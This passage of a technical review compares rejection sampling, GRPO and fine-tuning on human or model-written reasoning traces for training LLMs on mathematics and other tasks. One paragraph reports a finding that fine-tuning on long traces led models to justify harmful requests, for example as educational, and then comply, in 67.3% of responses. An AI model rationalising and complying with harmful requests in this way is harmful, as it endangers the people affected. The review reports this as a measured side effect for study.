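| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 | Up to 10 correct traces | Original | A few |
| RAFT | Several | The highest-scoring response | Current | Many, in small batches |

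### Fine-tuning as a policy gradient

Fine-tuning on a trace y for question x moves the model's parameters in the direction ∇ log π(y | x). If the model writes N traces and the developer fine-tunes on the correct ones, the update is proportional to

(1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where Rᵢ is 1 for a correct trace and 0 for a wrong one. Multiplying a wrong trace's contribution by zero has the same effect as discarding the trace. This is the policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, as Zelikman and colleagues showed for STaR.

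The match is exact only for the first update after sampling. Each update changes the model, so later updates on the same traces use samples from an older version of it. Many GRPO implementations also make several updates per batch, but they draw a new batch soon afterwards, whereas one-round rejection sampling may make thousands of updates on the same traces.

Because a baseline doesn't change the average update, training on fresh correct traces alone points in the same average direction as also training against the failures. The failures mainly reduce noise, which can still matter a great deal when each update uses only a few traces per question. The weights for a group of eight traces show the practical difference:

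| Correct traces out of 8 | Rejection sampling: correct / wrong | GRPO: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 |
| 2 | 1 / 0 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 7 | 1 / 0 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 / – | 0 / – |

Rejection sampling keeps training at full weight on questions that the model always gets right, while GRPO ignores them.

The methods also weight questions differently. If p is the model's chance of solving a question, training on every correct trace follows the gradient of p. Training on a fixed number of correct traces per question follows the gradient of log p, which is the gradient of p divided by p. GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, follows the gradient of p divided by √(p(1 − p)). A question with a 10% success rate therefore gets ten times as much weight with a fixed number of traces as with every correct trace, and 3.3 times as much with GRPO. None of these methods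 learns from a question if every sample fails.

*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reduces this imbalance by drawing more samples for hard questions. In a simplified version of its rule, the number of samples is proportional to G / √p, where p is the model's success rate on the question and G measures how strongly the question's correct traces would change the model. If G is the same for two questions, one with a 4% success rate gets four times as many samples as one with a 64% success rate. The full rule lowers the number for questions that look almost impossible, since their reference answers may be wrong.

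### Shaping as selection

In rejection sampling, an added reward can influence training only by changing which traces the developer keeps and how much weight each one gets. A filter sets a minimum standard. For example, the calculation check of Yuan and colleagues would reject a cookie trace that contained "4 × 2 = 6 dozen" and later recovered. It would accept "4 + 2 = 6, so each person gets 6", because the arithmetic is right even though the reasoning is nonsense.

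Ranking keeps only the highest-scoring traces. Dong and colleagues add any extra terms to the score before ranking, such as a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Because only the order matters, even a tiny bonus can determine which trace is kept. Between two correct traces, a length penalty of 0.001 per token selects the shorter one, just as a penalty of 0.1 would. True potential-based rewards add the same total to every complete trace for a question, so they cannot change the order, just as they cannot change GRPO's advantages. If every attempt fails, ranking selects the wrong answer with the best form, unless the developer skips such questions.

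The developer can also use the reward as a weight in fine-tuning, which ReST-EM's formula allows for any non-negative reward. If a correct trace earns 1.0 for good reasoning and 0.8 for poor reasoning, the better trace gets 25% more weight and both become more probable. GRPO would penalize the worse trace in a group where all the answers were correct, even if the difference were much smaller. Weighting is therefore a gentler way to use an unreliable quality score.

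Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2027), in *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*, use a model's own probabilities to rank traces. Their system, Evo-Rec, predicts what a customer will buy next. A teacher model writes several traces for each purchase history, and a scoring model measures

log π(item bought | history, trace) − log π(item bought | history)

The program keeps the trace with the largest gain, if that gain is positive. Choosing the best trace produced most of the benefit, and rejecting harmful traces produced less. The task is recommendation and the traces come from a teacher, so the result is only indirect evidence about models that learn from their own attempts at mathematics.

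Rejection sampling normally keeps or discards whole traces. The failed cookie trace has two correct steps before its wrong division, and rejection sampling discards all three. A progress reward could locate the mistake, but the developer would have to train on part of the trace to use that information.

### A close result on mathematics

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares RAFT with several reinforcement-learning algorithms on about 860,000 mathematics problems. At each iteration, the current model wrote four solutions to each of 1,024 problems. The paper also tests an improved version, RAFT++, which corrects for making several updates on the same samples. RAFT++ multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it, and clips the ratio as PPO and GRPO do. The table gives average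 accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| Policy gradient with rewards of +1 and −1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| The same, without all-correct and all-wrong groups | 56.4% | 28.5% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

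RAFT++ trains without failed traces, but it scored only 0.2 points below GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 points below it on LLaMA. Correcting for old samples with an importance ratio raised the Qwen score by 3.8 points, but using the ratio without clipping gave worse results than plain RAFT.

RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. The entropy of RAFT++'s outputs had dropped much more quickly, which made the model less likely to discover new solutions. On the LLaMA model, loosening the upper limit on how far one update could raise a token's probability kept the entropy steadier and improved the later stages of training.

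Xiong and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's advantage over the plain policy gradient to ignoring questions the model always gets wrong. With rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, all four traces for such a question receive −1. A constant reward has no effect on average, so these traces contribute only noise. Removing them gave the largest improvement in training reward. But subtracting each question's mean reward also gives these traces zero weight, and it did not improve the training reward, so discarding them can't be the whole explanation.

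Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern on five tests. RAFT++ and GRPO both scored 49.1% when used to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but GRPO led by 38.1% to 36.4% on the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Giving hard questions more samples raised the smaller model's score to 39.6% with RAFT++ and 40.4% with GRPO. For RAFT++, the change in sampling raised the score more than switching to GRPO did.

### A preregistered comparison

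*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tests whether GRPO's advantage comes from its objective or from the questions it effectively trains on. Chaudhry recorded the main hypotheses, predictions and success criterion before any training run, and published the results in October 2026. The task is to apply a series of operations to a range of integers. One problem starts with the integers from 3 to 51, keeps the even ones, keeps those divisible by 8, squares them, reverses their digits and asks for the lower median, which is 652. The program that generates the problems also calculates the answers, so the verifier has an exact answer for each one.

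Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of questions. The easy set had 100 questions the model usually solved, and the mixed set had 100 of varying difficulty. The curated set contained the 73 mixed questions that the model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. GRPO learns only from questions like these, so if it outperformed rejection sampling because it ignored the others, rejection sampling should have done as well on this set.

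For rejection sampling, the base model wrote all 192 traces per question before training began. GRPO sampled eight traces at a time from the current model over 300 steps. On the easy and mixed sets, each method used 19,200 traces. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for rejection sampling on each set but used a single published recipe for GRPO, so the tuning favored rejection sampling. Each result averages three runs, tested on 300 new problems with the model always choosing its most probable next token.

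| Training | Easy set | Mixed set | Curated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of rejection sampling | 65.9% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| Three rounds of rejection sampling | – | – | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 74.3% | 78.8% | 77.8% |

The untrained model scored 67.3%, so on the curated set GRPO gained about ten points and one round of rejection sampling gained nothing. The difference was 10.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 15.1. GRPO sampled 19,200 traces on this set and rejection sampling 14,016, but GRPO's lead was nearly as large on the other two sets, where both methods sampled the same number of traces. Chaudhry added those two comparisons after seeing the test results.

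Chaudhry predicted that curation would let rejection sampling recover most of GRPO's advantage. Instead, rejection sampling's accuracy was 2.7 points lower after training on the curated set than on the mixed set. This difference could be chance, since testing the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points, but it doesn't support the idea that GRPO's advantage comes from choosing questions. Curation made no clear difference to GRPO, which already ignores questions without mixed results. On the mixed set, the share of groups it ignored grew from under 30% at the start of training to more than 60% at the end.

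A limit of 4,352 tokens also affected the results. GRPO produced longer traces, and 7.6% of its answers on the curated set's test hit the limit and counted as wrong. Even if every cut-off GRPO answer was wrong and every cut-off rejection-sampling answer was right, GRPO would still lead by at least six points on each set. On longer problems unlike those in training, GRPO's lead with the curated set was only 3.0 points, which could be chance, but GRPO hit the limit on about a third of these problems. With twice the limit, the lead was 11.5 points.

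Most of GRPO's improvement on the mixed and curated sets was on hard problems. The untrained model solved 29% of the hard test problems. After GRPO it solved 58% with the mixed set and 53% with the curated one, but after one round of rejection sampling it solved at most 30%. Rejection sampling had few traces from hard problems to learn from. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 questions were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept traces. That is about 18 traces for each hard question and 112 for each of the others. Chaudhry did not limit the number of traces kept per problem. ReST-EM's limit of ten would have made the numbers far more equal.

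Two control runs used GRPO with rewards that ignored correctness. Rewarding any response that clearly stated a final answer gave 63.7%, and random rewards gave 47.7%, both below the untrained model. Each control was a single run on the mixed set, but the matching run with correct rewards scored much higher, at 78.7%. On this task, GRPO clearly learned from the verifier. The controls were needed because Qwen2.5-Math-7B might have improved with any reward.

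The controls also suggest that an apparent benefit of rejection sampling could come entirely from clearer formatting and from learning to stop in time. When the model sampled tokens instead of always choosing the most probable one, one round of rejection sampling raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, while the format-only reward raised it to 60.3%. GRPO reached between 70% and 77%.

Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the untrained model solved 98% of them at least once, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. The difference could be due to chance. GRPO made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. This result is relevant to the dispute about whether such training can add new abilities.

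### Reconciling the two results

Both papers call their simpler method rejection sampling, but the algorithms differ substantially. RAFT++ draws new samples from the current model at every iteration and corrects for the few updates made between rounds of sampling. Chaudhry's one-round version trains the model for about 1,660 updates on a curated set of traces that all came from the untrained model. Only the first of those updates matches the policy gradient exactly.

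Using three rounds of sampling instead of one closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap with GRPO. Fresh samples therefore seem to help, although the three-round version also made more updates and used more traces, and Chaudhry added it after seeing the first results. The other 7.7 points could come from any of five differences that the experiment does not separate: GRPO's 300 rounds of sampling, its use of failures, its weighting of questions, its higher learning rate or its larger number of traces.

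The studies also used very different amounts of training data. Xiong and colleagues drew on 860,000 problems, so they rarely needed to train on the same problem twice. Chaudhry used at most 100 questions and trained on the kept traces several times, which makes overfitting more likely. Singh and colleagues also saw overfitting when they repeated ReST-EM on their small set of programming problems.

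Xiong and colleagues' choice of model and test may also have hidden differences between the methods. Format rewards, and even random ones, have considerably raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores. If much of the model's improvement from 23.6% to 56% came from presenting answers properly, RAFT++ and GRPO would score similarly because both can teach that. Chaudhry's main test largely avoids this problem, since the format-only reward did not improve accuracy on it. The close result on LLaMA, which gains less from such rewards, suggests that formatting isn't the only reason RAFT++ did well.

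Rejection sampling may therefore come close to GRPO if it draws fresh traces at every step and limits the number from easy questions, but Chaudhry did not test this version. A single round of sampling from an untrained model is a weak substitute for GRPO, though fine-tuning on the curated set took only 5.9 GPU-hours, not counting sampling or tuning, compared with 25.1 for GRPO.

Neither study tested shaped rewards. Both compared ways of using a verdict on the final answer, so their results don't show whether a quality score works better as a filter or as a reward. A comparison between GRPO with a shaped reward and rejection sampling with only the verifier's verdict would not show this either, because the two methods would differ in both their algorithm and the information they use.

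### What failed attempts add

Samineni and colleagues (2025), as Chaudhry summarizes their work, argue that GRPO reduces to a filtered form of repeated fine-tuning. GRPO gives every token in a trace the same weight, so apart from clipping and the KL penalty, its update is a weighted sum of fine-tuning updates. Correct traces have positive weights, wrong traces have negative weights, and groups whose traces are all correct or all wrong contribute nothing. In their experiments, fine-tuning on both correct and wrong traces performed about as well as GRPO. The argument undermines the idea that GRPO does something fine-tuning cannot, but it does not show that developers can leave out wrong traces, because the fine-tuning in these experiments also used them.

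Training on failures can help preserve variety in a model's solutions. Suppose a model solves a problem with one correct method 30% of the time and with another 10% of the time, and fails the other 60%. Eight samples will miss the rarer method 43% of the time. When they do, fitting the model closely to the correct samples makes the rarer method less probable, so later rounds are even less likely to find it. Making the failures less probable instead frees up probability for both correct methods, including the one the samples missed.

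This fits the drop in entropy with RAFT++ and the results of Xinyu Zhu and colleagues (2025), which Chaudhry summarizes. They tested the two halves of the training signal separately. Reinforcing only correct samples raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered the chance of at least one success in many attempts. Penalizing only wrong samples often matched full GRPO. The loss of variety is not inevitable, however. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM improved PaLM 2-L for every number of attempts they tested, perhaps because it restarted from the original model and ran for only a few rounds.

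Small models may depend more on learning from failed answers. In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 1,800 GSM8K questions and averaged their accuracy on five mathematics tests. One training method was GRPO with all negative advantages set to zero.

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
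| None | 19.8% | 32.8% |
| GRPO | 25.6% | 37.3% |
| GRPO without negative advantages | 17.0% | 35.7% |
| RAFT | 8.7% | 36.0% |

The smallest model collapsed into very short responses within 20 steps when trained with either of the methods that ignored failures. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still improved, although its responses gradually became shorter. On Llama-3.2-1B, the third model, all three methods ended within about a point of each other.

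Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is indispensable, but their reward may have contributed to the collapse. It gave 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format, and their RAFT kept the highest-scoring response to each question. If all eight attempts failed, it would keep a well-formatted wrong answer and train the model on it. GRPO without negative advantages would also reinforce such answers. This would affect weak models most, because they fail more often. Full GRPO stayed stable with the same reward, which suggests that penalizing the other attempts helped. But the experiment can't separate the effect of removing negative feedback from the effect of training on wrong answers.

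Failed attempts are also useful outside the policy's own training. *V-STaR*, as the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes it, uses both correct and incorrect solutions to train a separate model that picks the best of several answers. This improved accuracy on mathematics and programming by 4% to 17% with LLaMA2 models. A model trained only on its successes gets no examples of its own reasoning going wrong. *EpiCaR* (2026) lists poorer calibration as a common drawback of STaR, meaning that the model's confidence becomes a worse guide to whether its answer is right.

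## Comparison with fine-tuning on human-written reasoning

GRPO and rejection sampling both train a model on traces it generated, so neither teaches it anything about a question it never answers correctly. Human-written traces can help with such questions because they may contain steps the model would not have generated. But in direct comparisons, models have usually learned more from a stronger model's traces than from human ones. Human traces have been most useful as preparation for reinforcement learning, particularly when the base model is weak.

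### What copying a trace teaches

Supervised fine-tuning gives every token of the human trace the same weight, so the model learns the writer's phrasing along with the arithmetic. The target is also fixed, so if the human solution to the cookie problem starts by counting dozens, training gives no credit to an equally good solution that starts by calculating the cookies per batch.

During fine-tuning on human-written solutions, the model never sees its own mistakes. It learns to predict each token after a correct human prefix, but on a new question it has to continue from its own text. If it writes "12 × 8 = 86", the human solutions contain no example of what to do next. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and never recovers from an error would solve 86% of three-step problems correctly but only 36% of twenty-step ones. Reinforcement learning trains on the text the model produces,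 including its errors and any corrections.

People also leave out steps. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, point out that people usually write up a solution after solving the problem. The write-up often gives a conclusion before the steps that support it and doesn't show how the solver found the solution.

Good human-written reasoning traces are also expensive. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) hired eight professional annotators to write 10,000 traces for a financial task and had two financial experts check them.

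### People, stronger models and the model itself

"Fine-tuning on reasoning traces" does not specify who wrote the traces, and a result for one kind of author may not hold for another.

| Who wrote the trace | Example | What the model can gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | GSM8K's worked solutions | Steps it would not find itself | Writers and checkers |
| A stronger model (distillation) | OpenThoughts, s1K | Steps it would not find itself | Access to a stronger model |
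| The model itself | Rejection sampling | Reliability on problems it sometimes solves | Sampling and a verifier |

*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) lists OpenThoughts and s1K among the datasets that large reasoning models generated. Good results with such datasets support fine-tuning on traces, but they are not evidence that human-written traces work well.

### DeepSeek's argument against imitation

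*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* argues against starting from human answers. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the answers that people provide.
2. Those answers often leave out reflection and verification.
3. A model that copies them therefore learns to reason without reflecting or checking.
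4. This can stop the model from exploring and finding better strategies during reinforcement learning.

The first step is true by definition. The second is plausible for textbook solutions, but a developer could ask people to include their checks. The third is less certain, because the model has already seen other human reasoning in pretraining. DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows that reinforcement learning can work without human answers to copy, but it does not establish the fourth step. That would take a second run from the same base model, this time starting with human answers.

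DeepSeek's next model, R1, did start with fine-tuning on a small set of traces that people had helped rewrite. DeepSeek collected thousands of questions, sampled several R1-Zero traces for each, and kept readable ones with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of them, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek did this mainly to make the traces more pleasant for users to read.

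Using this starting set is less of a reversal than it seems, because the reasoning came from R1-Zero and DeepSeek preferred traces that included reflection and verification. The choice is compatible with an objection to typical human solutions, but not to all imitation. DeepSeek also acknowledged that R1-Zero's raw traces might have potential beyond what people currently know how to write, so rewriting them could lose something.

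R1 kept improving after training on the starting set. R1-Zero solved 17.1% of the hard problems on the programming test LiveCodeBench, R1's first intermediate version solved 23.2%, and the final version solved 34.4%. R1 also received other training that R1-Zero did not, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the starting set.

### Asking people to include the detours

Du and colleagues tested whether people could write traces that work as well as a reasoning model's. They asked experienced contest solvers to write out their thinking on 50 mathematics problems, then revised the solutions three times. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each version and tested the resulting models on 256 contest problems.

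| Training traces for the 50 problems | Average accuracy | Accuracy of majority vote over 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Human, with detailed thinking | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, with labeled phases such as "But wait..." | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human, with simple cases added | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human, with steps in order of discovery | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| The last version, edited by a language model | 10.0% | 15.6% |
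| Written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview | 19.3% | 33.6% |

The human traces were nearly as long as QwQ's, so length is unlikely to explain the difference. A lack of reflection does not explain it well either. Adding reflection to the human traces did not help, and removing the ten most common reflective phrases from QwQ's traces lowered accuracy only to 18.7%. QwQ traces that ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, with 21.2% accuracy.

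Du and colleagues suspect that the human traces varied too much in style, since several people wrote them, but they did not test traces from a single writer. QwQ and the trained model also belong to the same family, which may have made QwQ's traces easier to learn from. Smaller Qwen models gained little or nothing even from QwQ's traces.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, examined this second explanation. They fine-tuned small models on human solutions and on solutions from Gemma-2-27B-IT, a larger model. They also had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without adding details.

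| Trained model and test | Human | Larger model, right answers | Larger model, wrong answers | Human, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH-500 | 17% | 23% | 19% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH-500 | 30% | 34% | 32% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39% | 58% | 59% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP (programming) | 40% | 49% | 43% | 45% |

Even when a larger model's solutions had wrong answers, fine-tuning on them worked better than fine-tuning on human solutions. They often contained sound steps and only a minor slip, and their wording was closer to what the trained model would have written. At the start of training on MATH, Gemma-2-2B's loss was 0.86 on human solutions and about 0.57 on the larger model's. These losses correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.42 and 0.57.

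However, familiar wording alone is not enough for good accuracy. When the larger model deliberately wrote thoroughly flawed solutions, the initial loss was just as low, but accuracy fell to 8%. Paraphrasing made the human solutions only slightly more predictable, so some of its benefit may have come from clearer explanations. Gemma-2-2B may also have learned very little from the human solutions, since it already scored 17% on MATH-500 with four worked examples in its prompt.

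### Human traces before reinforcement learning

ReFT (2024) was an early method that combined the two approaches. It briefly fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, then trained it with PPO on the same questions.

Pang and colleagues compared several ways of using human-written reasoning traces. In their main task, a model decides whether two numbers in a company's documents refer to the same fact. They trained Qwen3-8B and measured F1, which combines the share of predicted matches that are correct with the share of real matches the model finds.

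| Training | Human traces | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100,000 answers | None | 52.2% |
| Fine-tuning on traces | 10,000 | 57.6% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | None | 74.3% |
| Fine-tuning on traces, then reinforcement learning | 10,000 | 78.4% |
| The same, with fewer traces | 1,000 | 77.2% |
| The same, with a quarter of the traces made wrong | 1,000 | 77.7% |

Human traces helped reinforcement learning here, contrary to the last step of DeepSeek's argument. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting accounts of how many questions the reinforcement-learning-only run used.

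The number of traces mattered much less after reinforcement learning. On companies' annual reports, one of the two test sets, the model fine-tuned on 1,000 traces reached an F1 of 49.1%, compared with 59.4% for the one fine-tuned on 10,000. Reinforcement learning reduced this gap to 0.9 points. Pang and colleagues conclude that the traces mainly teach a procedure, which the model then learns to apply well through practice.

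They call a task "patterned" if the same procedure works every time. For example, to compare two numbers, the model locates them, works out what each means, matches up the names and dates, and decides whether the numbers agree. Contest mathematics is not patterned, because different problems need different strategies.

For patterned tasks, Pang and colleagues propose PARO, which uses a large reasoning model to write the reasoning traces. The model's prompt describes the procedure and includes two human-written examples, but not the correct answer. The table shows F1 after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The second task is to sort bank transactions into 62 categories.

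| Traces used for fine-tuning | Matching numbers (annual reports) | Sorting transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 human | 83.2% | – |
| 1,000 human | 82.3% | 87.2% |
| 1,000 from a reasoning model, without the procedure | 79.4% | 85.6% |
| 1,000 from PARO | 83.6% | 87.9% |

Training on PARO's traces matched training on a human-written set ten times larger, but training on 1,000 human traces also came within a point of that larger set. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the task needs few traces than that model-written traces are good. PARO's traces also outperformed the reasoning model's ordinary traces, which supports the idea that a clear procedure helps. People still had to define that procedure and provide the answers for reinforcement learning.

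### Traces as preparation for a weak reward

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested reinforcement learning with only eight questions, with labels that were wrong for 70% of the questions, or with majority votes instead of correct answers. Llama models did badly in these conditions. With eight mathematics questions, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had almost reached its maximum training reward by step 55 but gained only 10.8 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-1.5B took 170 steps and gained 32.1 points, though some of this may have come from better formatting.

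The researchers then prepared the base version of Llama-3.2-3B in four ways. All four included fine-tuning on the same 43,500 mathematics questions, with either full reasoning traces or only the final written solutions. Two also included further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The table summarizes the gains from reinforcement learning.

| Preparation | Eight questions | Majority votes | 70% wrong labels |
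|---|---|---|---|
| Final solutions | None | None | None |
| Reasoning traces | Modest | Modest | None |
| More pretraining, then final solutions | Little or none | Little or none | Modest |
| More pretraining, then reasoning traces | Largest | Largest | Largest |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on explicit traces is necessary for generalization under weak supervision. The evidence is strong for this Llama model, although fine-tuning on final solutions allowed a modest gain in one case. The conclusion is too broad for models in general, since Qwen improved without this fine-tuning. The traces also contained about four times as many tokens as the final solutions, so the two kinds of fine-tuning differed in length as well as content.

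The experiment shows that a weak reward can work if the model has already learned to reason, and that imitating reasoning traces is one way to teach a model to reason. It does not support using human-written traces in particular, because the traces came from OpenThoughts and were model-generated.

### Does fine-tuning only memorize?

Chu and colleagues (2025) summarized a comparison on synthetic tasks as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, point out that this comparison did not use long reasoning traces and that some later studies stopped training early.

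Ren and colleagues first reproduced the usual result. After one pass through 20,480 mathematics traces from Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics but had improved little, or got worse, on several other tasks. They then continued for seven more passes. Performance on many of the other tasks dipped, recovered, and ended above its starting level, so stopping after one pass had made fine-tuning look less general than it was.

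They also compared training datasets. The first three in the table used the same mathematics questions, and the fourth used the number puzzle Countdown.

| Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Human solutions | 74.8% | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
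| Model-written final solutions | 82.4% | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Model-written traces and final solutions | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Model-written Countdown traces | 91.5% | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The Countdown result is the hardest to explain as memorization, because a number puzzle contains no facts about science or programming. Ren and colleagues think the model learned general habits, such as trying an approach, checking it and backtracking.

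Fine-tuning on the human solutions lowered all five scores. But the solutions were short, varied in quality and sometimes skipped steps, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from human authorship and how much from poor data. Traces from DeepSeek-R1 worked about as well as those from Qwen3-32B, so the teacher did not have to come from the same model family.

In a further experiment, fine-tuning on these traces beat GRPO on all five benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning. Both methods used the same questions and number of updates. But the fine-tuned model learned from a stronger model's reasoning, and Ren and colleagues did not match total computation. The results undermine the claim that fine-tuning can only memorize, though they do not show that it is better than reinforcement learning.

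Fine-tuning on long traces also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The share of responses that justified the request, for example as educational, and then complied rose from 6.3% before training to 67.3% afterwards. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions gave a share of 31.0%.

### Distillation against direct reinforcement learning

DeepSeek compared the two methods on 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. It trained one with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and fine-tuned another on about 800,000 examples generated with R1.

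| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Distillation is clearly the better choice here for a developer who already has R1, but the comparison leaves out the cost of first training R1 to reason. DeepSeek concludes that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Developers can also combine the two methods, and DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to substantially improve its distilled models.

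Reinforcement learning alone may not work on a smaller model. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters produced longer and more repetitive traces without meaningful gains on AIME. However, Qwen2-Math-7B, which specializes in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, while its ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. The base model's existing knowledge therefore seems to matter as well as its size.

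### Revealing part of a trace

A developer can also use a human trace as a starting point for reinforcement learning, without training the model to copy it. The training program shows the model the first part of a correct solution, and the model has to finish it. On the cookie problem, the program might reveal everything up to "96 cookies" and leave only the division for the model.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) explains why revealing part of a solution helps. If a solution has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, its chance of solving the whole problem is pⁿ. With ten steps and p = 0.5, that is about one in a thousand. If the program reveals the first nine steps, the chance is one in two. Once the model has learned the last step, the program can hide the ninth, and so on back to the beginning.

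AdaBack adjusts how much of the solution it reveals separately for each question. Suppose it reveals 60% of a solution. If the model's average reward is below a set threshold, AdaBack next reveals a random share between 60% and the current upper limit, which starts at 100%. If the reward reaches the threshold, it next reveals between 0% and 60%. Occasionally it reveals nothing, because the model won't be given any of the solution in use.

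The researchers built a task to show the difference. For each of 16 input bits, the model writes a free bit of its choice and then a check bit. The check bit must be 1 if exactly one or all three of the input bit, the free bit and the previous check bit are 1, and 0 otherwise. A model that guesses gets all 16 check bits right about once in 65,000 attempts. With 1,024 training examples, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned the task in under 700 iterations with AdaBack. Fine-tuning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning taught it only the output format.

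They also trained Llama base models on mathematics problems with worked solutions:

| Training | GSM8K (1B model) | GSM8K (3B model) | Pairs of GSM8K problems (3B) | GSM8K in base 7 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 7.9% | 63.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 36.7% | 72.7% | 42.7% | 45.4% |
| AdaBack | 39.2% | 73.3% | 49.2% | 43.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then AdaBack | 43.2% | 70.7% | 42.2% | 49.9% |

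Fine-tuning on worked solutions made GRPO far more effective, especially where GRPO alone rarely or never succeeded, so imitating solutions can make exploration possible for weak models. But on the paired problems, AdaBack did better without fine-tuning first. Amani and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have narrowed the model's search too early, as DeepSeek feared.

An earlier method, R3, cuts every solution at several points and trains on all the pieces together. With the 1-billion-parameter model, R3 scored 41.5% on GSM8K, where solutions divide neatly into lines, slightly better than AdaBack. AdaBack did better on harder problems with less regular solutions. AdaBack brought no benefit when the model could already solve almost all the training questions, as with Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K. It also needs a complete correct solution for each question, so it doesn't reduce the work of writing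 traces.

### Choosing a method

If the base model almost never succeeds, a developer should start with traces or reveal parts of them to the model. Traces from a strong model, if available, are usually a better choice than human-written ones. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that fine-tuning on long traces led to higher accuracy than fine-tuning on short ones and made later gains from reinforcement learning easier. But a very small model may copy only the length of long traces. Ren and colleagues found that a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse after training on the same traces that greatly improved a 14-billion-parameter one. Human traces are most valuable for problems that no available model can solve.

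DeepSeek recommends supervised fine-tuning for tasks such as creative writing, where a reliable reward is hard to define. Some tasks without a single correct answer still allow a useful reward. In *Reasoning Before Translation*, An, Jungo and colleagues (2026) trained three models to translate Swiss legal texts and rewarded them for overlap with a reference translation. GRPO with this reward worked better than fine-tuning. Adding R1's reasoning to the fine-tuning data did not consistently help, so reasoning traces are not always worth obtaining.

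If every example of a task follows the same procedure, about 1,000 traces may be enough to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The experiments of Pang and colleagues suggest having people define the procedure and check answers before paying for thousands more traces.

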